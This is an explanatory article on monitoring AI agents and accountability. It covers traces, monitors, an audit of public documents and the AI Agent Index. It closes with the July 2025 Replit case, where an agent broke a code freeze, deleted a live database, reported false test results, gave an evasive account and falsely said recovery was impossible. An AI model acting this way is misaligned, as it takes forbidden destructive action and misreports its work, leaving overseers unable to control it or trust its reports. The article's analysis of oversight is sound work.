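# Monitoring AI agents in use: what it shows users, operators and regulators, and who answers for what agents do

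## What agent monitoring records and what accountability needs

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as files, browsers, accounts or other software. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can look something up in a company's records, change an entry, send an email about the change and move on to the next task. Much of its value comes from the fact that nobody has to watch each step, so the person who set the task often learns what happened only from a record, or from other software that reads the record for them. Agent monitoring means collecting these records and having a monitor (a person, a fixed rule or another AI model) check them, live or afterwards, and flag what looks wrong. Accountability concerns which people or organisations have to explain what an agent did, to whom, and what may happen to them if the explanation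 is poor.

Agent monitoring and accountability involve four kinds of party. The developer builds the model or the agent, the operator runs the agent, and the user gives it a task. An affected third party is anyone the agent's action affects who did not ask for it. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both developer and operator.

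### A refund request in six steps

Most current agents are built around a language model, which can only produce text. Other software, which *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls the harness, turns that text into action. The harness assembles a context from the operator's standing instructions, the user's task and everything that has happened so far, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short structured request such as "look up this order". The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back to the model. This loop continues until the model returns a final answer or somebody stops it.

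Most records come from the harness, since everything passes through it. A trace is the stored record of one run. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a research tool that keeps unusually full traces: the standing instructions, the complete context before each model call, every tool call, and every change to the agent's memory and the files it works on. The tool also saves both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, because a requested name may not correspond to a stable underlying model. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, found no common standard for traces and few formats that record reasoning, tool calls, messages between agents and changes in outside systems together.

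In an invented example, a customer of an online clothing shop wants to return a coat for a €120 refund, and a support employee hands the request to the shop's AI agent. The table lists what happens and what each party would normally see.

| Step | What the agent does | Employee (user) | Shop (operator) | Regulator | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives the customer's request and the instruction to deal with it | Both | Both | Nothing | Own request |
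| 2 | Looks up the order: delivery was 20 days ago | Nothing | Call and result | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 | Searches the shop's files and opens a returns policy with a 14-day limit | Nothing | Call and result | Nothing | Nothing |
| 4 | Writes in its reasoning: "Outside the window. Decline, offer a voucher." | Nothing | The text, if the model's provider passes it on | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5 | Marks the refund as refused and issues a €10 voucher | The ticket's new status | Call and result | Nothing | The voucher |
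| 6 | Emails the customer and reports to the employee: "Resolved in line with policy" | The report | Both messages | Nothing | The email |

The mistake is in step 3. In January the shop moved to a 30-day limit, and someone left the old policy in the folder. The customer had a right to the refund.

The employee has a message that all is well. The shop could find the error if it stores its traces and somebody opens this one. Its metrics dashboards would not help much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) separates traces from metrics, which are aggregate figures on cost, speed, success rate and tool use. This run would probably count as a success in the metrics, because the ticket was closed and no calls failed. The regulator has no information about the run until it receives a complaint, carries out an inspection or gets a report required by law.

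### Four things a monitor can watch

The most obvious things to monitor are the agent's actions, which are the calls in steps 2, 3 and 5 and the messages in step 6. Harnesses record actions fairly well, but they are worse at recording the context, such as who authorised an action and which rule applied. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) ran one checking tool over sample traces in six widely used formats, including those of Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Scores on Solozobov's measure of completeness ranged from 42.9 to 85.7 per cent, and the clearest gap across the formats was the model's reasoning. This was a small pilot, with one demonstration trace per format and one person classifying, so the exact percentages are weak evidence. The more general finding, that formats differ in what an investigator can recover from them, is more credible.

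A monitor can also read the agent's stated reasoning, the text in step 4, which researchers call the chain of thought. In the coat case it is very useful because it leads straight to the 14-day limit. But it may not reflect what drove the action. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents, treats this reasoning as "a claim to test, not a record" (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

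Besides text, a model produces internal activations, which are the numbers it computes between taking in its input and producing each word. Researchers can train small classifiers, called probes, to detect patterns in these numbers. This requires access to the model itself, which the developer has, as does anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own machines. A shop that rents a model over the internet does not have this access.

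Finally, an agent's effects in the world often fall outside the trace. The shop's trace can show that a mail server accepted the email in step 6, but not whether the customer found it in a spam folder three weeks later. Ren and colleagues show how an agent's records can differ from the actual outcome with a made-up trade, in which the agent's own books list 3,000 shares and the broker's statement lists 2,800.

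Ren and colleagues rank these kinds of evidence from lowest to highest: the agent's own reasoning, internal logs, tests that run the agent again, inspection of the model's internals, and confirmation from outside parties such as a broker or an exchange. The shop could test the agent by repeating the ticket with the old policy file removed. If the agent now pays the refund, the file probably made the difference, but one rerun would be weak evidence because agents do not reliably repeat their own decisions on identical inputs. The ranking reflects how independent the evidence is of the agent, which is a sensible criterion, but it is a poorer guide to how much the evidence explains. A bank statement proves that no €120 left the shop's account but doesn't show why, whereas the agent's reasoning in step 4 points to the reason. An investigator will usually want both kinds of evidence.

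### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

Much of the discussion about who should get to see such evidence goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and proposes three kinds of measure to increase it.

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output that shows an agent is involved. It might be a watermark on an image or a line of code at the start of a request to another company's software. The designer has to choose which outputs carry the mark, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent is involved. The mark can be accompanied by what Chan and colleagues call an agent card, which lists test results for the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind the agent. In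 the coat case, the customer could have seen from a reference number at the bottom of the refusal email that an agent handled the request, and could have quoted that number in a complaint. Making such marks hard to forge or remove is a separate technical problem.

Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, so that the operator can step in. It does not require a log. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app's filter, which can delete an abusive message immediately whether or not the company stores the conversation. Some cloud providers already offered business customers live abuse checks without lasting logs, though Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. A live monitor can also look across many agents at once. For example, prices that move together might point to collusion that no single agent's activity would reveal. When the monitor flags something,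 the operator can use a checkpoint, a pause before a consequential action, to hold the action until the user confirms it, much as a bank suspends a suspicious payment.

Live monitoring is limited because it has to judge actions immediately, so it works best on clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on using certain tools or leaking personal data. Suppose the shop held every refund above €100 for approval. This rule would not have stopped the agent in the example, because it paid no refund. Rules of this type guard against an agent that does too much, so they miss a wrongful refusal, which looks like caution.

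Activity logs, the third measure, let reviewers examine an agent's actions afterwards. A log records some of the agent's inputs and outputs, in varying detail. Companies other than the operator can also keep logs. The payments company behind the voucher in step 5 may log the requests it receives, but it can't see steps 2 to 4. With enough logs, a reviewer at the shop might notice forty refusals in one month, all between day 15 and day 30, and look for the cause. Some harms are visible only across many decisions. Chan and colleagues give the possible bias of an agent that hires staff over a long period as an example, and conclude that operators may have to keep logs long after the agent that produced them is retired. A reviewer has more evidence than the live monitor had, but the review comes too late to help the forty customers unless someone writes to them.

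All three measures depend on the operator, because an agent's inputs and outputs pass through the operator's systems. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware has no such intermediary. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could watch for very large deployments, but only as a partial substitute. Logging also reduces privacy, since a record of everything an agent did for a person comes close to a record of that person's affairs.

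Visibility differs from explainability, which is about whether anyone can understand why an AI system produced a particular output. The shop has good visibility into the coat case because it can establish which agent acted, for whom, with which tools and after opening which file. Explainability would require knowing why the model chose the old policy when the new one was in the same folder, and the trace may not show that. For many purposes this does not matter, since the shop can delete the old file and pay the customer without knowing why. It matters more when nobody can tell whether the same choice will recur.

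In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a short essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Chan cautions that information reduces risk only if somebody has a process for acting on it. The longer paper puts less emphasis on this point.

### Accountability

In 2007 the Dutch scholar of public administration Bovens complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* that the word "accountability" had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he proposed a narrow meaning for it. In this sense, accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Consequences range from fines to a ruined reputation, and they need only be possible. Without that possibility,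 Bovens argues, the actor is merely providing information. Openness alone is also not enough, because it supplies material that a forum could use but does not require any forum to look at it.

Suppose the shop publishes the complete trace of the coat case on its website. It has then given information, which is part of what Bovens asks for, but it has not justified anything. The trace does not explain why the old policy was still in the folder or why a refusal needed no human approval, and only people at the shop can supply those reasons. Publication also gives no one the standing to question the shop or impose consequences on it. Shi and DiFranzo, who build on Bovens, argue that an agent's log may be evidence in an accountability procedure but is not the procedure itself. They add that a person in the customer's position may need very little of the log. The action that concerned them, the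 authority claimed for it, the name of the responsible organisation and a route to correction may be enough. A route by which a person can challenge an action and obtain a review or a remedy is called contestability.

Bovens had public bodies in mind, which usually have forums set over them by law. A private company that runs an agent may have no forum for a given action apart from its own management, so whether one exists needs checking in each case. The actor can also be unidentified. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Chinese national identity system for agents, observes that one can watch "an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have no defendant".

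Causal responsibility, which concerns what brought an outcome about, is easy to confuse with accountability. A common test asks whether the harm would have occurred without the act. The refusal would not have happened without the agent's call in step 5, but the same is true of the old file, whoever left it there, and perhaps the employee who passed the ticket on. Bovens calls the resulting difficulty the problem of many hands. One way to deal with it is to hold the organisation as a whole to account and let it decide internally which individuals are responsible.

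Legal liability is the duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Employers can owe damages for what their employees do, and a person who causes harm by lawful conduct may owe nothing. Only human beings and legal entities such as companies or states can be liable. An AI agent is neither, so *Operational Agency* (2026), a work of legal theory, treats the agent as an "evidentiary bridge" to the people and companies behind it.

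Liability and accountability can each exist without the other. The shop could pay the customer €120 to end the matter and never explain its conduct to anyone. An ombudsman with no power to fine could question the shop closely and publish the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) summarises the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's worry about stopping at liability, which is that once one party has paid, everyone else who contributed to the harm escapes responsibility.

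A refund dispute over a chatbot's advice shows that accountability sometimes needs little recording, though the chatbot was not an agent. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked in the reply, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, applied for the reduced fare, and got no refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

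Every part of Bovens's relation was present. Air Canada was the actor and had to respond to the claim. It argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told customers. Christopher Rivers, the Civil Resolution Tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all of it, and he ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 dollars in damages, interest and fees. The main evidence of what the chatbot had told Moffatt was a screenshot Moffatt had taken. Air Canada offered no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need any to reach its decision. Moffatt could see the misleading words on the screen, but the customer with the coat cannot see step 3, and a screenshot of the refusal email would not show it.

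### Four questions

For any action by an agent that somebody objects to, the distinctions above come down to four questions.

- What went into the record? In the coat case the actions did, and the reasoning may have. The authority for the refusal did not, beyond the instruction to deal with the ticket.
- Who could read it? The shop could. The customer, who had the strongest reason to look, could not.
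- Could they understand it in time? Access to a trace does not guarantee that a reader will find the fault in it. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, on which the best method named the agent at fault in 53.5 per cent of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent. "In time" depends on the action. A shop can still pay a late refund, but nobody can unsend an email.
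- Who had to answer for the outcome? So far, in the coat case, nobody. The customer has a voucher and a polite refusal, and does not know that there is a trace to ask for.

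## An audit of 63 public documents about agents

The customer with the coat could not stop the refusal, get a second opinion on it or take a complaint anywhere, and a trace does not provide a way to do any of these things. Shi and DiFranzo, computer scientists at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, compared how much public information there is about such safeguards and about agents' tools and records. Their audit of August 2026 covers 63 public documents published since 2020.

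### What counted as visible

Forty-six of the documents are research papers. The other 17 are six pieces of technical documentation, three engineering notes, three governance frameworks and five assorted items, such as a security taxonomy and a policy commentary. To be included, a document had to describe a system that does more than answer a single prompt, show at least one mechanism between the model and the outside world, and give enough detail to judge at least two functions. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents for their detail, so the sample probably reveals more than a random one would.

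One primary coder then marked each function in each document as present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable. "Present" required explicit evidence and enough detail to recognise what the function does. "Partial" meant that the document mentioned a mechanism but left its role vague. The rules for controls were strict:

- A general promise of a "human in the loop" counted as only a partial checkpoint unless the document made clear when the human steps in and for which actions.
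- Independent validation needed a checker separate from the agent, or one that worked from different evidence. Asking the same model again did not automatically qualify.
- Recovery meant undoing, pausing, compensating for or repairing an effect in the outside world. Trying the same task again did not count.
- A feedback form with no documented route to a review was not enough for contestability.

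| Function | Present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Traces or monitoring | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint placement | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(Three rows add up to 62 because the function did not apply to one document.)

Only one document clearly addresses contestability, and it is a general framework for designing AI systems that people can challenge. None of the documents that describe a working agent clearly addresses it. Thirty documents clearly acknowledge that agents affect third parties, but almost none of them explains what an affected person could do.

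Research papers might leave complaints procedures to somebody else. The 17 other documents give some evidence against this explanation, because 11 are clear about tool use and 9 about traces, but only one is clear about checkpoints. Seventeen is a small number, though, and a complaints procedure is more likely to appear in a company's terms of service or on its support pages, which are not among the audit's categories.

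The size of the gap may be overstated. Only documents with a mechanism such as a tool interface could enter the sample, which partly explains the high count for tool use. The distinction between "present" and "partial" matters even more. If both count, checkpoints rise from 6 documents to 46, validation and recovery to 40 each and contestability to 29, against 55 for tool use and 60 for traces. The controls still come last, but the gap is much smaller. One person decided which label applied, and Shi and DiFranzo report no estimate of how often a second coder would have agreed. They also ran an automated word search over the texts, which found language about tools and traces at a mean rate of 0.49 and language about checkpoints, repair and appeals at 0.11. This supports the direction of the result, although a document can mention rollback without offering it.

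The audit measures how much an outsider can find out, and a person harmed by an agent usually starts as an outsider. It can't show which controls exist, because a company may have an excellent appeals desk and never mention it in a paper about its agent.

### The argument about supervision

Shi and DiFranzo build these counts into a larger argument, which they call the reduced-supervision paradox. It has four premises.

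1. People value agents because they do not have to watch every step.
2. The need for checking remains, so the work moves into the harness and to the organisation that controls it.
3. What outsiders can see of the harness is mostly tools and traces.
4. People who get only a trace have to find and prove errors themselves, often when it is too late to stop the action.

The audit concludes that companies can offer observability, the ability to see what an agent did, in place of accountability. A company can point to its logs even though nobody has gained the power to stop, judge or repair anything.

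Few people dispute that agents save users attention. Shi and DiFranzo do not want to give that up by having users approve every action, because constant prompts teach people to click yes. They would have agents pause only before actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

The need for checking does move, but it is less clear that the work moves with it. In the coat case, the employee stopped looking up the returns policy and nobody else at the shop took over. Software can also do some checks so quickly that little work is left to move. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools and allows, blocks or holds each call before it takes effect. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. Like other live monitors,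 though, it works from rules that somebody has written, so it would not detect that the shop's returns policy was out of date. The work that moves is therefore mostly deciding what the rules should be and whether they still fit, and it moves only if the organisation gives somebody the job.

The evidence for the premise about what outsiders can see is the audit itself, with the reservations above. The premise may overestimate how much traces reveal. According to Nian and colleagues, current tools rarely record retries, approvals and handoffs as distinct events. In their example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text and a person approves the new version. If the log holds only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent fixed the problem or found a way around the rule. Such a log could still count as "present" in the audit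 if a document described it clearly enough.

When people have to prove an error themselves, the outcome depends heavily on the institution they face. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 real disputes over AI systems and sorted the institutions' responses into six types: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting the ways to complain, defending the algorithm, avoiding scrutiny, and making small concessions and delaying. A good trace would help against a flat denial of responsibility, and the paper lists clear attribution of the harm among the factors that shape how a dispute ends. But a trace does little against delay or a closed complaints channel, and even a regulator that has established the facts can fail. The face-recognition company Clearview AI did not comply with fines under EU data protection law, and having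 no establishment or assets in the EU protected it. The 43 disputes were well-documented, high-impact cases about AI in general, so they are a weaker guide to ordinary complaints about agents. They still support the premise and suggest that it understates the problem, since better evidence would leave several of the obstacles in place.

Some technical writing treats records and accountability as nearly the same thing. Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, a manifesto for engineering agents as dependable services, list "observability/accountability" as a single principle, although their plans also include approval gates and ways to revoke an agent's authority. Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable without good records, which Shi and DiFranzo could accept. But the formal definition Nian and colleagues give goes further, making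 accountability achievable once an auditor can work out, from the record alone, whether the agent complied with policy and which component or chain of components was responsible. Unlike Bovens's definition, it doesn't require anyone to justify anything to anyone else. It also doesn't require anyone to put anything right.

So the substitution does occur in the documents, but an audit of them can't show whether a visible trace leads customers, managers or regulators to ask for less. Shi and DiFranzo have no data from users or affected people, and they propose interviews and complaint audits as the next step. They are right to conclude only that observability can replace accountability. Claiming that it usually does would require that evidence.

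### An airline cancellation in seven stages

Shi and DiFranzo examine an action by following it through seven stages, from permission to contestation, and looking for the point where the connection breaks. One of their examples, airline customer service, draws on a benchmark called Tau-bench. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), tests customer-service agents on simulated customers and contains a complete airline policy, which the invented case below applies.

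Daniel books a trip for himself and his friend Priya, with travel insurance, and Priya pays him her half in cash. A week before departure he falls ill and asks the airline's agent to cancel his flight. The policy lets the agent cancel if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the insurance covers the customer's reason, and Daniel's insurance covers illness. But nobody, including human employees, may change the number of passengers in a booking, so the agent prepares to cancel all of it. It asks Daniel whether it should cancel the reservation and refund $640 to his card. He says yes, and Priya doesn't find out until she gets to the check-in desk.

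| Stage | What to ask | What a complete log would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised what, and for which people? | Daniel's user ID and his request |
| Action | Which step had the real consequence? | The cancellation call, with its time and booking number |
| Trace | What connects the request to the effect, and who can see it? | Every message, lookup and call, in order |
| Checkpoint | Where could somebody still have stopped it? | The agent's question and Daniel's "yes" |
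| Validation | Who or what checked it, using which evidence? | The agent's own comparison of the booking with the policy |
| Recovery | Who can undo or make up for it, and by when? | The refund to Daniel's card |
| Contestation | Who can challenge it, who reviews the challenge, and what remedy follows? | Nothing |

Every entry in this log is accurate, and the agent obeyed the policy. The problem is that Daniel's user ID gave him control of the booking, which is not the same as authority to cancel Priya's trip. Nobody asked for her consent, so the log has no record of it.

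Action and trace are the strong parts of the path. An engineer could establish within minutes that one call cancelled two seats. However, Nian and colleagues prove that if a log leaves out a field on which a rule depends, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many other events it contains. To confirm that Daniel's cancellation was allowed, an auditor would need to see the insurance and the reason he gave. Both are in the log, so the auditor would find that the agent complied and close the file.

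The agent asked for confirmation at the right moment, but its question was incomplete and went to only one of the two people affected. The policy requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit "yes" before any action that updates the booking database. Shi and DiFranzo would have the question name the affected travellers. Daniel might have stopped if the agent had told him, "This cancels two seats, yours and Priya's." The airline could also write a rule that holds any cancellation for more than one passenger until all of them agree. A program like Aegis should be able to enforce that rule.

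The agent checked its own work, so validation was hardly independent. According to the policy, the airline's cancellation software does not test whether the conditions are met, so no other part of the system would have caught the mistake if the agent had misread the insurance terms. But an independent check against the policy would not have helped Priya. The cancellation would have passed, because the fault is in the policy, which treats a booking as belonging to one person.

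Daniel recovers his money within five to seven business days. But Priya's seat may already belong to someone else, and the policy has no procedure for restoring a cancelled booking. She can buy a new ticket at the current price. The policy allows compensation only for complaints about cancelled or delayed flights, and her flight is leaving on time.

Lastly, Priya can hardly begin to contest the cancellation. The agent will ask for a user ID and a reservation number, and the reservation is under Daniel's ID. She does not know that an agent cancelled it, and she has no reference number for the cancellation. The policy names nobody who reviews disputes. Under it, the agent transfers a customer to a human employee only when the request is outside what the agent can do, and must deny requests that conflict with the policy.

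According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a work of philosophy, people can use the power to demand an answer only if the records are available and the organisation recognises their standing to ask. The airline has excellent records and could already give Priya a full answer, but it has not recognised her standing to ask.

A real airline would probably have a complaints department, and Priya might have a legal claim against the airline or Daniel. The policy doesn't cover disputes, but it exists to test agents, so the omission isn't evidence of how airlines behave. The omission does show that a team can specify an agent's task in detail, down to how many free bags a silver member gets, without deciding what happens when somebody objects.

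Shi and DiFranzo suggest a reference number for each consequential action, a named reviewer and a period during which the company must keep the evidence. They have not tested these proposals. They also warn against responding to cases like Priya's with more logging, which would expose more of the travellers' data without giving either of them a remedy. Not every action needs all seven stages, since an agent that only looks up a flight time leaves nothing to undo.

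### What companies disclose about their agents

Each item in the audit is a document, and several documents may describe related systems. The AI Agent Index, a public database run by researchers at several universities, is a useful comparison because each of its entries is a product. The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), narrows 95 candidates to 30 prominent agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information as of 31 December 2025, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They did not test how the agents behave. The companies had four weeks to correct the drafts, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

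Staufer and colleagues' result resembles the audit's. They found no public information for 227 of their 1,350 fields (17 per cent). Of the 240 fields on safety, eight for each agent, 135 had none (56 per cent). Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders was available for 23. Only four agents had safety documents of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 of the agents have frontier levels of autonomy, and of those 13 only these four have a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. For other agents, there may be a safety report on the underlying model, but it was written without knowledge of the tools and permissions that another company later added.

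An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had already found plenty of information about what agents can do and little about how developers manage the risks. The team has since changed its selection criteria and most of the index's fields, so comparing the two editions does not show a reliable trend.

The Index and the audit agree less on monitoring. Traces seemed well covered in the audit, which included many research papers, but products provide them less consistently. Ten of the 30 agents in the Index give users detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and another six show summarised reasoning without the detailed tool calls. Twelve have no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether anyone can monitor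 an individual run.

Ways to intervene, by contrast, look better in the Index than in the audit. Developers document a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. A stop button is much weaker than a checkpoint, though, because somebody has to be watching and press it in time, and Daniel's cancellation took a single call. Fewer agents are documented as asking for confirmation before risky steps. Three command-line agents ask before they edit files or run commands, and four browser agents ask before steps such as logging in or paying. Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, carries on by itself once the user has started it.

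None of the Index's 45 fields covers recovery or contestation, so it can't be used to check the audit's findings on them. Its closest evidence is about disclosure. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Someone in Priya's position might therefore never learn that an agent was involved, and so not know what to complain about.

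The Index also shows that there are often several organisations behind an agent, so the work of checking it doesn't always move to a single one. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build their own agents from templates, and these run on OpenAI's models. Actions need a person's approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when a record changes can run without it. HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use the product, and the customers can't inspect the model. If such an agent wrongly changes a customer's record, HubSpot, OpenAI and the business using the agent can each reasonably regard part of the checking as somebody else's job.

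## The database deletion at Replit in July 2025

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted the live contents of the database behind Jason Lemkin's app after he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin invests in software companies and runs SaaStr, a community for their founders. Replit, a company in California, sells a browser-based service for building software with an AI agent. It supplied the agent, the workspace and the database, so Lemkin depended mainly on one supplier, whereas a business that builds an agent on HubSpot depends on several. Much of the story is public because Lemkin posted about the project almost daily.

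Lemkin was "vibe coding", which means describing the software he wanted in ordinary language and letting the agent write it. The database listed 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies as business contacts, by SaaStr's count. Software teams normally keep a development database for experiments and a separate production database for real users. Lemkin's app used one database for both, which SaaStr admits nobody on its team had expected.

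Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Conventional teams can enforce a freeze through access settings, but Lemkin's consisted of instructions in the chat and a line in a project file that read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The model received these words as part of its context, and no software blocked commands that violated them.

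### What Lemkin saw, and when

| Date (2025) | What the agent or Replit did | What Lemkin saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July | The agent had built a prototype in a few hours | Praised it in a blog post |
| 17 July, daytime | The agent rewrote core pages, but also produced invented data and false test results | Noticed the false results and carried on |
| Time unknown | The agent deleted the production data | Nothing |
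| 17 July, evening | The agent reported an empty database, then admitted deleting it and said nobody could restore it | Posted screenshots on X |
| 18 or 19 July | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had offered help on the 18th | Tried the rollback function, which worked |
| 20 July | Masad published a statement, and the agent broke another freeze | Concluded that users could not enforce a freeze |

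Sources differ by up to a day on when Lemkin reported the deletion. The copies of his posts in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) are dated 18 July, while The Stack places his account on the evening of Thursday 17 July. Time zones probably explain the difference.

There was no alert when the data disappeared, and Lemkin learned of the loss from the agent. According to PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, the agent told him that the system had worked when he last logged in, but that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his reaction that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had done it. The agent did not say that it had deleted the data until he asked directly.

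### The agent's account, the action record and the database

The agent attributed the deletion to a command called `npm run db:push`. This explanation is plausible because commands of this kind change a database's structure to match the app's code, and Prisma, which makes database tools, warns that they can delete any data that no longer fits.

The agent's explanation, however, leaves the order of events unclear. In the fullest version, quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent wrote that it ran the command because the database already appeared empty. It added that the command seemed safe because Drizzle, the software that manages the database's structure, had reported "No changes detected". If both statements are true, the data had probably gone before the agent ran the command, perhaps removed by an earlier command from the same agent. Alternatively,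 a faulty query may have made the database look empty, and the command then deleted the data. The agent also told Lemkin that its command had replaced the existing tables with empty ones, which fits the second explanation better.

A log of every command, with its time and result, would probably settle what happened. Replit ran the platform and was in the best position to have such a log, but neither Replit nor Lemkin appears to have published one. The press worked from Lemkin's screenshots of the chat. Replit did publish Masad's statement of 20 July, which confirmed that its agent "in development deleted data from the production database". This is much better evidence than the agent's admission, because Replit could examine its own systems and had good reason to prefer another explanation. It establishes that the agent deleted the data, but not which command did it or why.

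The database itself was the best evidence of whether the data had gone and whether anyone could bring it back. The agent had told Lemkin that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. When Lemkin tried it anyway, the data came back. (A passage from Fast Company in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery, whereas Lemkin says that he did it.)

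Rollback had covered databases for about two months by then. Soto (2025) explains the process in *Replit App History*. Neon, the company that hosted the databases, kept a history of every change, typically for up to seven days. Each checkpoint in a Replit project corresponded to a moment in that history. To roll back, Replit asked Neon for a branch of the database as it stood at that moment and replaced the current version with it. Tables deleted from the current version could therefore be recovered from the history. The agent's false statement was dangerous because a customer who believed it for more than seven days could have lost the data for good.

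Replit's public instructions also described the rollback function. According to the passage quoted by The Stack, a rollback reverses both database changes and the agent's conversation context. It can therefore remove part of the evidence from the project, so a user who wants to know what happened should save the conversation first.

### Why the confession is weak evidence

The agent's admissions made the story famous. It wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", ignored its instructions and destroyed months of work in seconds. Many headline writers treated its account as an explanation of the event.

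A person's confession is credible partly because the person remembers the act and usually has something to lose by admitting it. A language model generates a confession as it does any other reply, by producing text that fits the context it receives. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Torsten Volk, an industry analyst, as saying that a model "just predicts what 'sounds right'". If the earlier commands and their results are still in the context, the model can report them accurately, much as a stranger could after reading the same transcript. But the context does not contain the internal computation that led to a command, so when asked for a reason, the model can write one that suits the situation, such as "I panicked", a familiar human explanation after an accident, whether or not it describes the cause.

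Lemkin's question also contained most of the agent's answer. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that he asked the agent to confirm that it had "deleted our entire database without permission" during the freeze. The agent said yes and repeated the accusation almost word for word. Shortly before, it had written only that something had cleared the data. The first message may have been evasive, or the second may have been overly agreeable, and the text alone cannot show which. If Lemkin had asked a neutral question, such as a request to list every command since the last checkpoint with its output, he could have compared the answer with a log. Another useful test is to accuse the agent of a deletion that never happened and see whether it confesses.

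The agent's confession was only partly accurate. Masad confirmed the deletion, and the agent had been told to change nothing. But it wrongly said the personal data was permanently lost. Its reference to "months of work" is also doubtful, unless it meant collecting the contacts, because Lemkin had been building the app for about nine days. When he asked the agent to rate the severity of its conduct, it gave itself 95 out of 100. By then its context gave it every reason to agree that things were terrible, so the score is not further evidence of how severe the conduct was.

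The same caution applies to the claim that the agent lied about the rollback. Masad said the agent had no access to the relevant internal documentation, so a confident guess is the simpler explanation. SaaStr says the false statement nearly prevented the recovery, so the harm was much the same whether the agent lied or guessed. Lemkin told Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, that knowing what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent's word about the database and found out that "it was wrong".

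### Replit's response

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He did not blame Lemkin. NDTV quotes his promise to refund Lemkin "for the trouble" and to conduct a post-mortem to determine exactly what had happened. The coverage does not include the amount of the refund, but Lemkin had reported $607.70 in extra charges for three and a half days' work on the app, and more than $200 for one further day. Replit does not appear to have published the post-mortem.

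In Bovens's terms, Replit was the actor and the forum was mostly the audience on X. Replit accepted blame and offered a remedy within three days, but it gave little public justification. Lemkin had a large following and a story that newspapers wanted, which most customers who lose a database do not have.

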